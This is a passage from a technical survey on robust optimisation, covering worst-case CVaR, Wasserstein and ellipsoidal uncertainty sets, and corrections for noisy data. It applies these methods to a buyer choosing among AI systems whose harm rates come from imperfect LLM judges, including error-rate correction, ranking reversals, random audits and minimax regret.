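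The same bound has a shorter proof. If the worst 5% of losses average k above the mean m, the other 95% must average k/19 below it. The variance s² is then at least 0.05k² + 0.95(k/19)² = k²/19, so k can't exceed s√19, or about 4.36s. A loss that equals m + 4.36s with probability 5% and m − 0.23s otherwise reaches this limit.

The table compares the number of standard deviations to add to the mean for a normal distribution and for the worst case.

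| Confidence level β | Normal distribution | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.67 | 9.95 |

The difference grows quickly with β because the mean and standard deviation reveal little about the far tail.

For a portfolio, the worst-case CVaR at 95% is −w'μ + 4.36√(w'Σw). This depends only on the portfolio's mean and standard deviation, so an investor who minimises it subject to a return target chooses a portfolio from Markowitz's efficient set. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, proves the same for a broad class of risk measures, including all those that average the possible losses with more weight on the worse ones. The worst-case value of each is the mean loss plus some multiple of the standard deviation. Someone who knows only the mean and standard deviation therefore gains little from a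 more refined measure of the tail.

Paç and Pınar show that if the means are also uncertain and lie in an ellipsoid with the same shape as the return covariance, the ellipsoid's radius is added to the multiplier. In their model, the investor can hold a riskless asset but must reach a target return even under the worst means, so uncertainty about the means can lead the investor to hold more of the risky assets. If the best available Sharpe ratio (expected return above the riskless rate, divided by standard deviation) is 0.5 and the ellipsoid has radius 0.1, the worst-case ratio is 0.4, and the investor needs 25% more of the same risky mix to reach the target. With a radius above 0.5, no portfolio reaches the target.

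Lotfi and Zenios allow errors in the means and covariances together. Their set is an ellipsoid of radius δ around estimates from S past observations, so a large error in the means leaves less room for one in the covariances. The multiplier becomes the largest value, over k between 0 and 1, of

√(β/(1 − β))·√(1 + δ√(2(1 − k)/(S − 1))) + δ√(k/S)

where k is the share of the squared radius that goes to the means. With 120 observations, δ = 3 and β = 95%, errors in the means alone raise the multiplier from 4.36 to 4.63. Errors in the covariances alone raise it to 5.14, and the worst combination to 5.19. Allowing for the shape of the tail had already more than doubled the normal figure of 2.06, so in this example it matters more than errors in the estimates.

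Lotfi and Zenios also prove that worst-case value-at-risk equals worst-case CVaR in this setting. Paç and Pınar derived a smaller multiplier for value-at-risk, but Lotfi and Zenios trace it to an unstated assumption that the minimising t is unique, which is false for the two-valued loss above.

Lotfi and Zenios suggest setting the radius by collecting estimates from several securities analysts, centring the ellipsoid on a kind of average, and making it large enough to contain every estimate. A buyer of AI systems could do the same with estimates from several judges, though the ellipsoid would be too small if the judges agreed only because they were all lenient.

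### A Wasserstein ball around past losses

Wozabal (2012), in *Robustifying Convex Risk Measures*, uses a ball of distributions around a central estimate. The ball contains everything that can be made by moving probability mass an average distance of at most ε. (Blanchet and colleagues limited the average squared distance.) The two results are

worst-case mean loss = mean loss + ε‖w‖

worst-case CVaR = CVaR + ε‖w‖/(1 − β)

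where ‖w‖ is the dual norm of the weights, as for the mean-variance penalties. At β = 95%, the penalty on CVaR is 20 times the penalty on the mean.

The factor of 20 arises because only the worst 5% of cases affect the CVaR. The worst distribution moves only those cases and leaves the other 95% unchanged. Moving 5% of the mass a distance of 20ε gives an average movement of ε, the most allowed, and raises the tail's average loss by 20ε‖w‖. For a portfolio with everything in one asset, an average error of half a percentage point in the return data can add 10 percentage points to the CVaR.

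The factor depends on how the ball measures distance. If the ball limits the root-mean-square distance to ε, long moves count more, and Wozabal's general formula gives a factor of 1/√(1 − β), or 4.47 at β = 0.95. An investor therefore can't reuse a radius chosen for one kind of ball with the other.

Because both penalties use the same norm, they favour the same kind of diversification. When a buyer picks a single AI system, ‖w‖ is always 1, so the ball adds 20ε to every system's CVaR. This can push some systems over an acceptance threshold but can't change their ranking.

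### Which errors affect CVaR most

Minimum-CVaR portfolios are often unstable when an investor estimates them from data. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) measures one source of this instability. Its "worst-case sensitivity" is the rate at which the worst-case result rises as the ambiguity set starts to grow from zero. For CVaR, this sensitivity is always a measure of the spread of losses beyond the value-at-risk, and the type of ambiguity set determines which measure.

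| What the set limits | Sensitivity of CVaR depends on |
|---|---|
| A smooth divergence, such as Kullback–Leibler | The standard deviation of the excess over value-at-risk |
| Total variation: how much probability can move between outcomes | The largest loss minus value-at-risk |
| The percentage by which any outcome's probability can rise | CVaR minus value-at-risk |

For total variation, moving a small probability *a* to the largest loss raises CVaR by *a* × (largest loss − value-at-risk)/(1 − β). With the six losses above and the worst quarter as the tail, the value-at-risk is 10 and the CVaR is 30. Moving one percentage point of probability then adds 1.2. If the largest loss were 100 instead of 40, the CVaR would be 70 and the same move would add 3.6. A long tail therefore raises the CVaR and makes it more sensitive to errors.

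Gotoh and colleagues tested this on 1,082 monthly returns of 30 industry indices. The portfolio with the lowest 90% CVaR had a long tail of losses, which made it vulnerable to small changes in the probability of extreme months. They then solved two robust versions, one with the total-variation set and one with the set that caps each probability's rise, and chose the sizes of the sets so that both portfolios had about the same CVaR. Both robust portfolios were less sensitive than the original by either measure, but the total-variation portfolio reduced total-variation sensitivity more.

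A badly chosen uncertainty set can increase exposure to some errors, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the type of error. In another of their examples, a shop minimises its expected cost when demand is uncertain. The plain solution was to order 24 items. The robust order was 44 with a divergence set, but 18 with the set that caps each probability's rise. Ordering 18 lengthened the tail of high costs, which made the shop more exposed to errors in the probability of extreme demand than it was under the plain solution.

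### CVaR of yes-or-no harm

On a yes-or-no safety test, let the loss be 1 for a harmful result and 0 otherwise, and let p be the harm rate. For t between 0 and 1, Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression is

t + p(1 − t)/(1 − β)

This is a straight line in t, so its minimum is at one end: p/(1 − β) at t = 0, or 1 at t = 1. Hence

CVaR = min(1, p/(1 − β))

At β = 95%, harm rates of 1%, 2% and 3% become CVaRs of 20%, 40% and 60%. At harm rates of 5% or more, the CVaR is 100% because harmful results fill the whole tail, so a system with a harm rate of 6% ties with one at 30%. At β = 99%, systems start to tie at a harm rate of 1%.

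Below that point, CVaR ranks systems the same way the harm rate does. An acceptance threshold of 4% on the harm rate is the same as a threshold of 80% on the 95% CVaR. The standard error also grows by a factor of 20. For a harm rate of 3% on 1,000 tasks, the CVaR is 60%, and the standard error rises from 0.54 to about 10.8 percentage points.

Robust versions don't add anything here either. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε lets the harm rate rise to p + ε, so the worst-case CVaR is min(1, (p + ε)/(1 − β)). A buyer could make the same decision by adding ε to the measured harm rate, except where the cap at 1 creates ties.

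The formula based on mean and standard deviation does worse, because it doesn't account for the loss being either 0 or 1. For a harm rate of 1%, the standard deviation is 9.9 points and the formula gives 44%, but the true CVaR is 20%. For a harm rate of 10%, it gives 141%, which is impossible. The mean determines the whole distribution for yes-or-no harm, so this kind of protection guards against distributions that can't occur.

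### Graded severity

CVaR can add information if the test also records how bad each harm is. The table shows three hypothetical systems with the same average severity per task, where harm is rated from 0 (none) to 10 (worst).

| System | Harms | Harm rate | Average severity | 95% CVaR | 99% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% of tasks at severity 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4% of tasks at severity 5 | 4% | 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
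| C | 2% of tasks at severity 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 4 | 10 |

C ranks best by harm rate and A ranks best by CVaR, while the average does not distinguish the three. Someone who cares mainly about severe harm would want the CVaR ranking.

But the 95% CVaR doesn't separate B from C, although C's harms are twice as severe. Both systems have harms on fewer than 5% of tasks, so the tail contains all their harms plus some harmless tasks, and its average is 20 times the overall average. Severity therefore has to be graded, and the tail also has to be smaller than the share of tasks with any harm, for at least some of the systems. If harm rates are around 1% to 4%, as in many of the examples above, the confidence level has to be 99% or more. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the 99% CVaR is the average of only the ten worst results.

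A monthly total is also a graded loss, even if each task is scored yes or no. Two systems with the same harm rate can have different monthly CVaRs if one fails in bursts. If failures are independent, the harm rate again determines the monthly CVaR.

The top of the scale limits how bad the worst case can be. With a Wasserstein ball, the worst-case CVaR on this scale is

min(10, CVaR + ε/(1 − β))

At the 95% level, a radius of 0.1 severity points raises the robust CVaR to 3 for A and to 6 for B and C. B and C reach 10 at a radius of 0.3, and A does at 0.45. At the 99% level, C is at 10 even with a radius of zero, B reaches 10 at 0.05, and A at 0.09. If the buyer thinks that severity ratings could be wrong by a tenth of a point on average, the robust 99% CVaR is 10 for all three systems, so the buyer can no longer use it to choose among them.

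## Theorems on data that are themselves mismeasured

The guarantees above assume that every observation is correct, so they don't cover a judge's consistent mistakes. A smaller group of theorems deals with decisions based on faulty data. These theorems work well when the decision maker knows how the faults arise, but this is hard to establish for a judge.

### Why more data does not help

Let P be the true distribution of outcomes, and let O be the noise model, which gives the probability of each recorded value for each true value. Together they determine P′, the distribution of recorded values. Farokhi (2023) points out in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* that the empirical distribution of the recorded data approaches P′, not P, as the sample grows.

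If a judge catches 70% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, it will flag about 5% of outputs from a system whose true harm rate is 4.4%. On 1,000 tasks, the usual 95% margin is about 1.4 points, so the interval runs from 3.6% to 6.4% and includes the true rate. On 10,000 tasks, it narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4% and no longer includes the true rate.

The wording of a test can have the same effect. Li and Ni (2026) note in *Measured or Real?* that if one prompt wording makes every question easier, averaging over more questions does not remove the shift.

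### Enlarging the ball

One remedy is to make the Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the true distribution. *Distributionally-Robust Machine Learning Using Locally Differentially-Private Data* (Farokhi, 2020) does this for data that people share only after adding random noise to protect their privacy. The ball is centred on the noisy data, and its radius depends on the strength of the privacy protection, the spread of the data and the size of the problem. For linear and logistic regression, the result is again a penalty on the dual norm of the coefficients.

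For yes-or-no harm, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the difference between their harm rates. With the judge above, the measured rate minus the true rate h is 0.02 − 0.32h, which stays within two percentage points of zero for any true rate up to 12.5%. A buyer who is sure the true rate is no higher than 12.5% can add two points to the radius. Without any such limit, the buyer has to add 30 points, because the judge would miss 30% of the outputs of a system that always did harm.

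The buyer cannot remove the extra two points from the radius by running more tasks. Farokhi (2023) raises this objection to enlarged balls in general, arguing that they are useful only when the noise is small.

### Pulling the ball back

The alternative in Farokhi's 2023 paper is to leave the ball small and use the noise model to work backwards. The ambiguity set contains every clean distribution that the noise would turn into something close to the recorded data:

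{Q : O⋆Q is within ε of the recorded data}

Here O⋆Q is the distribution the recorded values would have if Q were the true distribution. Farokhi measures closeness by total variation, the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

The true distribution P is in this set exactly when P′ is in the ball around the recorded data. The ball therefore only has to allow for sampling error, and its radius can shrink to zero as the number of observations grows. With K possible outcomes and N observations, a radius of √(max(K, 2·ln(2/α))/N) ensures, with confidence at least 1 − α, that the true expected loss of the chosen decision is no higher than its worst-case expected loss over the set. Finding the worst distribution in the set is a linear program.

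The table applies both remedies to a measured rate of 5% from the same judge. The true rate is 4.4%.

| Tasks | Data treated as clean | Ball enlarged by 2 points | Ball pulled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6–6.4% | 1.6–8.4% | 2.4–6.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.6–5.4% | 2.6–7.4% | 3.8–5.0% |
| 100,000 | 4.9–5.1% | 2.9–7.1% | 4.2–4.6% |
| No limit | 5.0% | 3.0–7.0% | 4.4% |

Suppose the acceptance threshold is 5%. With the enlarged ball, the buyer rejects this system however long the test is. With the pull-back, the buyer accepts it on 100,000 tasks. (These ranges use the ordinary margin for a proportion. Farokhi's formula works for any discrete distribution but is much looser here, at 8.6 points for 1,000 tasks instead of 1.4.)

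Farokhi proves that the decisions converge to the best one if the noise is mild enough. With two outcomes, the smallest chance of a correct label has to be more than twice the largest chance of a wrong one. The judge above barely meets this condition, since 0.70 is more than 2 × 0.30, but a judge that caught only 50% of harmful outputs would not. Farokhi suggests the condition may be unnecessary whenever only one clean distribution could have produced the recorded one. This is the case for a yes-or-no judge as long as it flags harmful outputs at a different rate from harmless ones.

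Farokhi added privacy noise to data on about 2.26 million loans, then predicted interest rates from loan size and credit rating. With heavy noise, the pull-back overtook ordinary regression as the data grew, even though the noise violated the condition. With light noise, ordinary regression was already almost as good as regression on clean data, so the pull-back had little room to improve on it.

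### When noise makes the guarantee better

Total variation takes no account of how far apart two values are. Recording a 5% return as 5.1% counts as much as recording it as −40%. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, therefore use the Wasserstein distance d. In their main model, the recorded value is X + E, where X is the true value and E is independent noise with a known distribution. If F is a candidate distribution for X, T(F) is the distribution of X + E that follows from it, and F̂* is the recorded data, their ambiguity set is

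{F : d(T(F), F̂*) ≤ ε}

The investor picks the weights with the highest worst-case expected utility over this set. The utility function is concave, so the investor is risk-averse.

Hsieh and Gan choose ε so that the ball contains the true distribution of recorded values with probability 1 − β. The pulled-back set then contains the true F with the same probability, and whenever it does, the investor's true expected utility is at least the worst-case figure. This guarantee holds for a finite sample, but ε shrinks slowly as the sample grows when there are many assets. With ten assets, halving ε takes 1,024 times as much data. The shrinkage is this slow because the ball has to cover the whole distribution, a requirement Blanchet and colleagues avoided.

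They then compare the pull-back with a ball of the same radius built as if the noisy data were clean. If the noise is mean-preserving, meaning that recorded values are right on average for every true value, the pull-back never gives a lower worst-case utility than the ball. Such noise spreads outcomes without changing their mean, and a risk-averse investor dislikes spread. Each F in the pulled-back set has a noisy version T(F) in the ball, and T(F) is no better for the investor than F. The worst F is therefore no worse than the worst distribution in the ball, provided the ball can include every value the noisy data can take.

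This advantage can disappear if the noise is biased. Hsieh and Gan show that a bias of at most δ can lower the guarantee by up to λδ, where λ is the rate at which the ordinary guarantee falls as its radius grows.

A better guarantee also doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. In their numerical example, Hsieh and Gan divide transmission power among three types of wireless user. They compare the utilities that the two methods guarantee, but not how the allocations perform on new data.

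The guarantee holds only for the exact problem, not for their convex program. The program matches each recorded point to noisy values generated separately for that point. The exact problem allows other matchings, so the program can miss the worst distribution and give a worst-case estimate that is too optimistic. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the program has no finite solution once the radius is smaller than the average size of the noise, which will eventually happen as the data accumulate.

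Yes-or-no labels are mean-preserving only if they are perfect. The judge above gives an average label of 0.02 to harmless outputs, whose true value is 0, and 0.70 to harmful outputs, whose true value is 1. The comparison theorem therefore doesn't cover safety judges, and the pull-back can be the more cautious method. For example, if the judge caught only 50% of harmful outputs, a measured rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of 6.3%, and a buyer who treated the labels as clean would be too optimistic.

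### The least pessimistic protection

Van Parys (2022), in *Efficient Data-Driven Optimization with Noisy Data*, gives a more general argument for caution. A method disappoints when the true cost of its decision exceeds the cost it predicted. Adding a large margin to every prediction makes disappointment rare, so Van Parys looks for the method that predicts the lowest cost in the long run among those whose chance of disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−rN), where N is the sample size and r is a chosen rate.

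The best method uses every clean distribution Q for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded data and O⋆Q is at most r, after a little smoothing. This is also a pull-back, with a different measure of closeness. Any other method that gives the same protection, and whose predictions and decisions vary continuously with the data, predicts a cost at least as high, up to an arbitrarily small amount. This holds for every possible true distribution, which is much stronger than being best only in the worst case.

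Smoothing is necessary when the noise is continuous. Without it the set would be empty, because a finite list of points is infinitely far, in this divergence, from any distribution with a density. Binary labels don't cause this problem.

Van Parys also shows how the divergence relates to the Wasserstein distance. One part of the divergence measures how unlikely the unseen clean data would be under Q, and the other is a transport cost for turning those data into the recorded ones. The noise model sets that cost, which for normally distributed noise is the squared distance divided by twice the noise variance. A transport distance is therefore a natural choice for noisy data, but the right one depends on the noise.

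The theorem is about very large samples, so it doesn't show how much a buyer with 1,000 tasks would gain. Like both pull-back methods, it also takes O as given.

### How well anyone knows a judge's errors

Farokhi defends the assumption that the noise is known with two examples. Organisations that add privacy noise often publish its distribution, and sensor makers give the error in a datasheet. An LLM judge has no such published specification, so evaluators have to estimate its error rates by comparing its verdicts with human labels.

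For a yes-or-no judge, the pull-back with unlimited data amounts to a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation for the measured rate, m = h·q₁ + (1 − h)(1 − q₀), for the true rate:

h = (m − (1 − q₀))/(q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here q₁ is still the judge's catch rate and 1 − q₀ is its false-flag rate, so the denominator, known as Youden's J, is the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. It must be positive, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as the judge doing better than random guessing.

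The table shows what a measured rate of 5% means for three judges.

| Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Calculation | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 0.03/0.68 | 4.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.03/0.48 | 6.3% |
| 70% | 4% | 0.01/0.66 | 1.5% |

With an acceptance threshold of 4%, the buyer should reject the system in the first two cases and accept it in the third. Raising the false-flag rate by two points changes the corrected rate more than lowering the catch rate by 20 points does, because harmless outputs are much more common than harmful ones. Near the first row, each extra point of false-flag rate lowers the corrected rate by about 1.4 points, while each extra point of catch rate lowers it by less than 0.1 points.

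A buyer may know only that the judge catches 50–70% and wrongly flags 2–4%. The buyer can still pull the ball back through every noise model in those ranges, but even with unlimited tasks, the true rate could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.3%. That range is wider than the enlarged ball's 3% to 7%, so uncertainty about the noise model can cancel all the gain from pulling the ball back.

More human labels would narrow the range. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both error rates from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled. Suppose this sample has 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful outputs, and the judge then grades 100,000 tasks. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from the calibration set, so grading more tasks would barely reduce it. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the standard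 error would be 0.1 points.

The calibration set also has to resemble the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that correcting with known error rates removes the bias exactly, but rates estimated from a convenience sample give the wrong correction if riskier content is also harder to label.

The formula also gives a negative corrected harm rate, which is impossible, whenever the measured rate is below the assumed false-flag rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to a judge that compares reviewers' comments, replaces negative results with zero. That zero would be a poor reason for a safety buyer to be confident, since the assumed false-flag rate could be too high.

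Fiedler warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, because it divides by J. Li and Ni found a similar failure in a different correction, which divides a correlation by estimated reliabilities. It returned correlations above one in 70 of 100 cases.

### When the ranking survives

If the judge has the same error rates for every system, the false flags cancel in a comparison. For systems A and B,

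m_A − m_B = J(h_A − h_B)

With the 70%/2% judge, a true gap of three points appears as about two. The systems' order is still correct as long as J is positive, so the buyer needs the correction only to compare a system with the acceptance threshold.

A judge whose error rates differ between systems can reverse their ranking. Suppose A has a true harm rate of 4% and B has 6%, and the judge catches 70% of the harm from both. It wrongly flags 4% of A's harmless outputs but only 2% of B's, perhaps because A warns about dangerous subjects more often. A's measured harm rate is then 6.6% and B's is 6.1%, because the extra false flags add 1.9 points to A's score while its lower true harm rate subtracts only 1.4. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the general condition for a reversal, which is that the effect of the differing error rates must be larger than J times the true gap, so rankings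 of systems with similar true harm rates are the most vulnerable.

Correcting both scores with one system's error rates can make the comparison less accurate. If the buyer applies B's rates to both, B's corrected score is exactly 6% but A's is 6.8%, so the false gap grows from 0.6 points to 0.8. Li proves that such a correction removes the shrinkage but divides the effect of the differing error rates by J. On successive versions of coding agents, reusing the old version's error rates raised the average comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

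This can happen even when the judge doesn't know which system it is grading. Suppose it catches 90% of blatant harm and 30% of subtle harm, whichever system produced it, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. If A does blatant harm on 3% of tasks and B does subtle harm on 6%, A's measured harm rate is 4.6% and B's is 3.7%. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) derive the exact bias this causes when evaluators reuse one pair of error rates for agents whose work differs. Judges can also favour models from their own provider. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the apparent order of the models changed after the researchers excluded the judge that came from a model's own provider.

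Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably fix the bias. If the judge catches a certain kind of harm 40% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts catches it only 35% of the time. Majority voting does improve detection of the kinds of harm that the judge already catches more than half the time, so Ameur and colleagues conclude that the bias can grow or shrink.

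A separate noise model for each kind of output would solve the problem in principle, but it needs many labels. Ameur and colleagues sorted agents' work into 48 types and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures for each type. The types that qualified made up 21% of the work with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. For the other types, the data don't determine the answer without further assumptions. If 1% of a buyer's tasks are of a kind that nobody has labelled, the harm rate is uncertain by one percentage point, however many tasks the judge grades.

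### Replacing the noise model with random audits

A buyer can avoid modelling the noise by having people check a random sample of the outputs under test. For each output, Ameur and colleagues start with a prediction based on the judge's verdict. If a person has checked the output, they subtract the prediction from the person's label, divide the result by the probability that the output would be picked for checking, and add this to the prediction. The average of these values over all outputs is unbiased even if the predictions are bad, because the evaluator sets the probabilities and so knows them exactly.

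Suppose the 70%/2% judge grades 10,000 outputs and people check a random 1,000 of them. The standard error of the estimated harm rate is about 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.65 from the 1,000 human labels alone. Checking flagged outputs about four times as often as unflagged ones, while still checking 1,000 in total, reduces it to 0.45. The judge therefore reduces the amount of human labelling needed, but some is still necessary.

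In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting with a single pair of error rates gave success rates that were wrong by up to 24.5 points, and never produced the right ranking in 250 runs. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. If the human labels are right, the remaining error comes from having too few observations, and the ordinary robust theorems cover that kind of error.

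## Theorems on picking one system when errors are shared

A buyer without human audits has to choose using scores that still contain the judge's errors, and usually has to pick one system. The portfolio theorems let each weight take any value. When one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the penalties become very simple, and some stop affecting the choice. The derivations below for single picks, small traffic splits and regret are original. They apply published formulas to a short list of AI systems, which the portfolio papers don't cover.

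### What the penalties do to a single pick

A norm ball of radius r, or the matching Wasserstein ball from Blanchet and colleagues, adds the same penalty, r, to every choice of a single system. The penalty can change which systems pass the acceptance threshold but not which one looks safest, so the buyer could get the same result by lowering the threshold by r.

An ellipsoid gives

worst-case harm rate = mᵢ + κσᵢ

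where σᵢ is the standard deviation of system i's whole score error, shared and system-specific parts together. This can change the ranking, because it penalises systems whose scores are less reliable. But σᵢ comes from the diagonal of the error covariance matrix Ω, and the correlations are off the diagonal. Two systems get the same worst-case harm rates whether one lenient judge caused both their errors or the errors have nothing in common.

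The buyer still has to choose κ. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, avoids this by fixing the requirement and asking how much error each option can withstand before it fails. For a threshold T, system i can withstand

(T − mᵢ)/σᵢ

Ben-Haim shows that if the errors are normally distributed, the option with the highest figure also has the best chance of meeting the requirement. The same is true for any other distribution with the same shape for every option. To rank the options, the buyer needs to know only the relative sizes of the errors, so doubling every σᵢ would leave the order unchanged. But it would change how likely the chosen system is to pass, so the buyer can't decide whether to reject every system without knowing the errors' actual sizes.

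### The norm as a belief about correlation

Correlation does matter for a traffic split. Suppose every system's score error has standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Because the traffic shares add up to one,

w'Ωw = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)‖w‖₂²)

With ρ = 0, the ellipsoid's penalty is κσ‖w‖₂, the same as for a round (ℓ2) ball of radius κσ. With ρ = 1, the penalty is κσ for every split, the same as for a square box (an ℓ∞ ball). So a buyer who chooses a norm also chooses a correlation, perhaps without meaning to.

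| What the ball limits | Penalty for an even split among n systems | Correlation that gives the same penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single error (ℓ∞) | r | 1 |
| The Euclidean length of the errors (ℓ2) | r/√n | 0 |
| The sum of the absolute errors (ℓ1) | r/n | −1/n |

The ℓ1 ball suits errors that offset each other. A judge who hands out a fixed number of wins would make errors roughly like that, since overrating one system means underrating another. A lenient judge overrates all the systems, so the errors don't offset.

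With ten systems, the round ball cuts the penalty for an even split to 0.32r. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the penalty should be 0.95r. A buyer who used the round ball would think that splitting had removed about two-thirds of the uncertainty when it had removed about 5%.

### Three systems and a threshold

Suppose systems A, B and C have measured harm rates of 2.0%, 2.4% and 2.5%. The standard deviation of the score error is 1.0 percentage point for A and 0.4 for B and C. The acceptance threshold is 3.2%, and κ is 2. The table gives worst-case harm rates in per cent. Its last two columns differ only in the correlation between B's error and C's.

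| Choice | Measured | Round ball, r = 1 | Square box, r = 1 | Ellipsoid, independent | Ellipsoid, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 2.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| C | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Even B–C split | 2.45 | 3.16 | 3.45 | 3.02 | 3.23 |

Under the ball, only A passes as a single pick, although its score is the least reliable. Under the ellipsoid, A fails and the pick is B, which just meets the threshold. The pick switches from A to B at κ = 0.67, so even a mildly cautious buyer would prefer B. By Ben-Haim's measure, A can withstand 1.2 standard deviations of error, B 2.0 and C 1.75. If the true rates are normally distributed around the measured ones, A, B and C have about an 88%, 98% and 96% chance of meeting the threshold, respectively.

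Under the round ball, B and C each fail the threshold, but an even split between them passes. This makes sense if the errors are independent, because they then partly offset each other. The ellipsoid with independent errors also favours the split, with a worst case of 3.02%. When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the split's worst case is 3.23%, which fails the threshold and is slightly worse than B alone.

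The even split passes only if the correlation is below about 0.76. Above 0.875, sending any traffic to C raises the worst case above that of B alone. The right decision therefore depends on how the judge's errors on B relate to its errors on C, which the buyer can't learn from either system's score alone.

### Comparing systems with each other

The error in the measured gap between two systems is eᵢ − eⱼ, where eᵢ is system i's score error. Its variance is

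Var(eᵢ − eⱼ) = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρσᵢσⱼ

The standard deviation of the gap between B and C is 0.57 points if their errors are independent and 0.18 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. So the correlation that makes splitting useless also makes it easier to tell which system is safer. The error cancels completely only if it adds the same amount to both scores. A's error is 2.5 times the size of B's, so even with a correlation of 1, the standard deviation of the gap between them is 0.6 points.

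Operations researchers have studied this problem in computer simulations that compare options such as hospital schedules or stock policies. Every simulation uses the same estimate of demand, so every result contains an error from the same source. He and Song write in *Introductory Tutorial* that a decision maker can still pick the best option from wrong estimates if those estimates rank the options correctly.

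Song and Nelson, in *Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, illustrate this with a shop that reorders when its stock falls to 20 items. It can restock up to 50, 55, 60 or 65. True demand averages 26 items a day, and restocking to 55 is cheapest. The shop would still pick 55 if it estimated demand at 25 or 27, but it would pick 50 if it estimated 24 and 60 if it estimated 28. If the error in demand changed every option's cost by the same amount, the shop would pick 55 whatever its estimate. Restocking to 65 is not cheapest at any of these estimates, so the shop can rule it out without knowing true demand.

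The usual robust rule judges each option by its own worst case. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (Fan, Hong and Zhang, 2019) applies this rule to a finite list of plausible distributions. Its procedures have at least a preset probability of selecting the option whose worst case is best. In one application, a hospital had at most 138 records of a given type of operation for each surgeon, and statistical tests could not rule out either of two common distributions for how long the operations took.

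Song and Nelson object that such a pick will often do badly under the true distribution. In the shop example, if demand could be anywhere from 24 to 28, the robust rule restocks to 60, which is cheapest only if demand is 28. But Fan and colleagues found that their rule lowered costs in a simulated queue and in the hospital's scheduling problem. They don't claim that worst-case analysis is generally better than averaging over the plausible distributions.

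The worst-case rule can also score each option under a different assumption. Suppose one judge gives A a harm rate of 1% and B 4%, while another gives A 4.1% and B 3.9%. The worst cases are 4.1% for A, from the second judge, and 4.0% for B, from the first, so the rule picks B. But A is three percentage points better according to the first judge and only 0.2 points worse according to the second, which most buyers would take as a reason to prefer A.

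*Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song, 2025) avoids this by looking for the worst case of each pairwise difference, with both options under the same distribution. For k options, this takes k(k − 1) optimisation problems. An option stays on the list if, for each rival, at least one plausible distribution makes it better than that rival. When the samples are large, the list contains the truly best option with a chosen probability. In the paper's experiments, the list was shorter than the one from an earlier method that assumed a particular family of distributions, and it contained the best option more often.

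Under a similar rule for the three AI systems, the buyer would drop C only if the measured 0.1-point gap between B and C exceeded κ standard deviations of the error in that gap. For κ = 2, the correlation between the errors of B and C would have to exceed 0.99. A short list may therefore contain several systems even when they share most of their error.

If the list is long because the options are nearly equal, Song and Nelson say that any of them is acceptable and that the decision maker can choose the one with the best worst case. If it is long because the uncertainty is overwhelming, they say it may be better to wait for more data.

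### Regret

Minimax regret, the rule that Huang, Zhu and colleagues used for CVaR, picks the option whose worst-case shortfall against the best alternative is smallest. *Relative Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Hauser, Krishnamurthy and Tütüncü, 2013) applies it to mean-variance portfolios, with a view to fund managers, whose pay often depends on how they do relative to competitors.

For a single AI system, regret is its true harm rate minus the lowest true rate on the menu. This equals the largest of the differences hᵢ − hⱼ over the systems j, so a shared error cancels. Each difference is a weighted sum of harm rates, with weights of +1 and −1, and the ellipsoid formula gives

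maximum regret of i = the largest value, over rivals j, of mᵢ − mⱼ + κ√Var(eᵢ − eⱼ)

or zero if all these values are negative. Hauser and colleagues show that minimising maximum regret is computationally hard in general for portfolios with an ellipsoidal uncertainty set. It is easy here, since three systems require only six differences. It also stays manageable for traffic splits, because the best choice in hindsight is always a single system.

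The next table gives the results for A, B and C, in percentage points, when every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| System | Worst-case harm rate | Maximum regret, independent errors | Maximum regret, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.75 | 0.93 |
| B | 3.2 | 2.55 | 1.73 |
| C | 3.3 | 2.65 | 1.83 |

A buyer who minimises regret picks A, while one who minimises the worst-case harm rate picks B. Because A's error is large, its true harm rate could be far above 2% or close to zero. If it is close to zero, a buyer who picked B has missed a much safer system. Regret depends on both possibilities, but the worst-case harm rate depends only on the first. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid serious harm therefore has a reason not to rely on regret alone.

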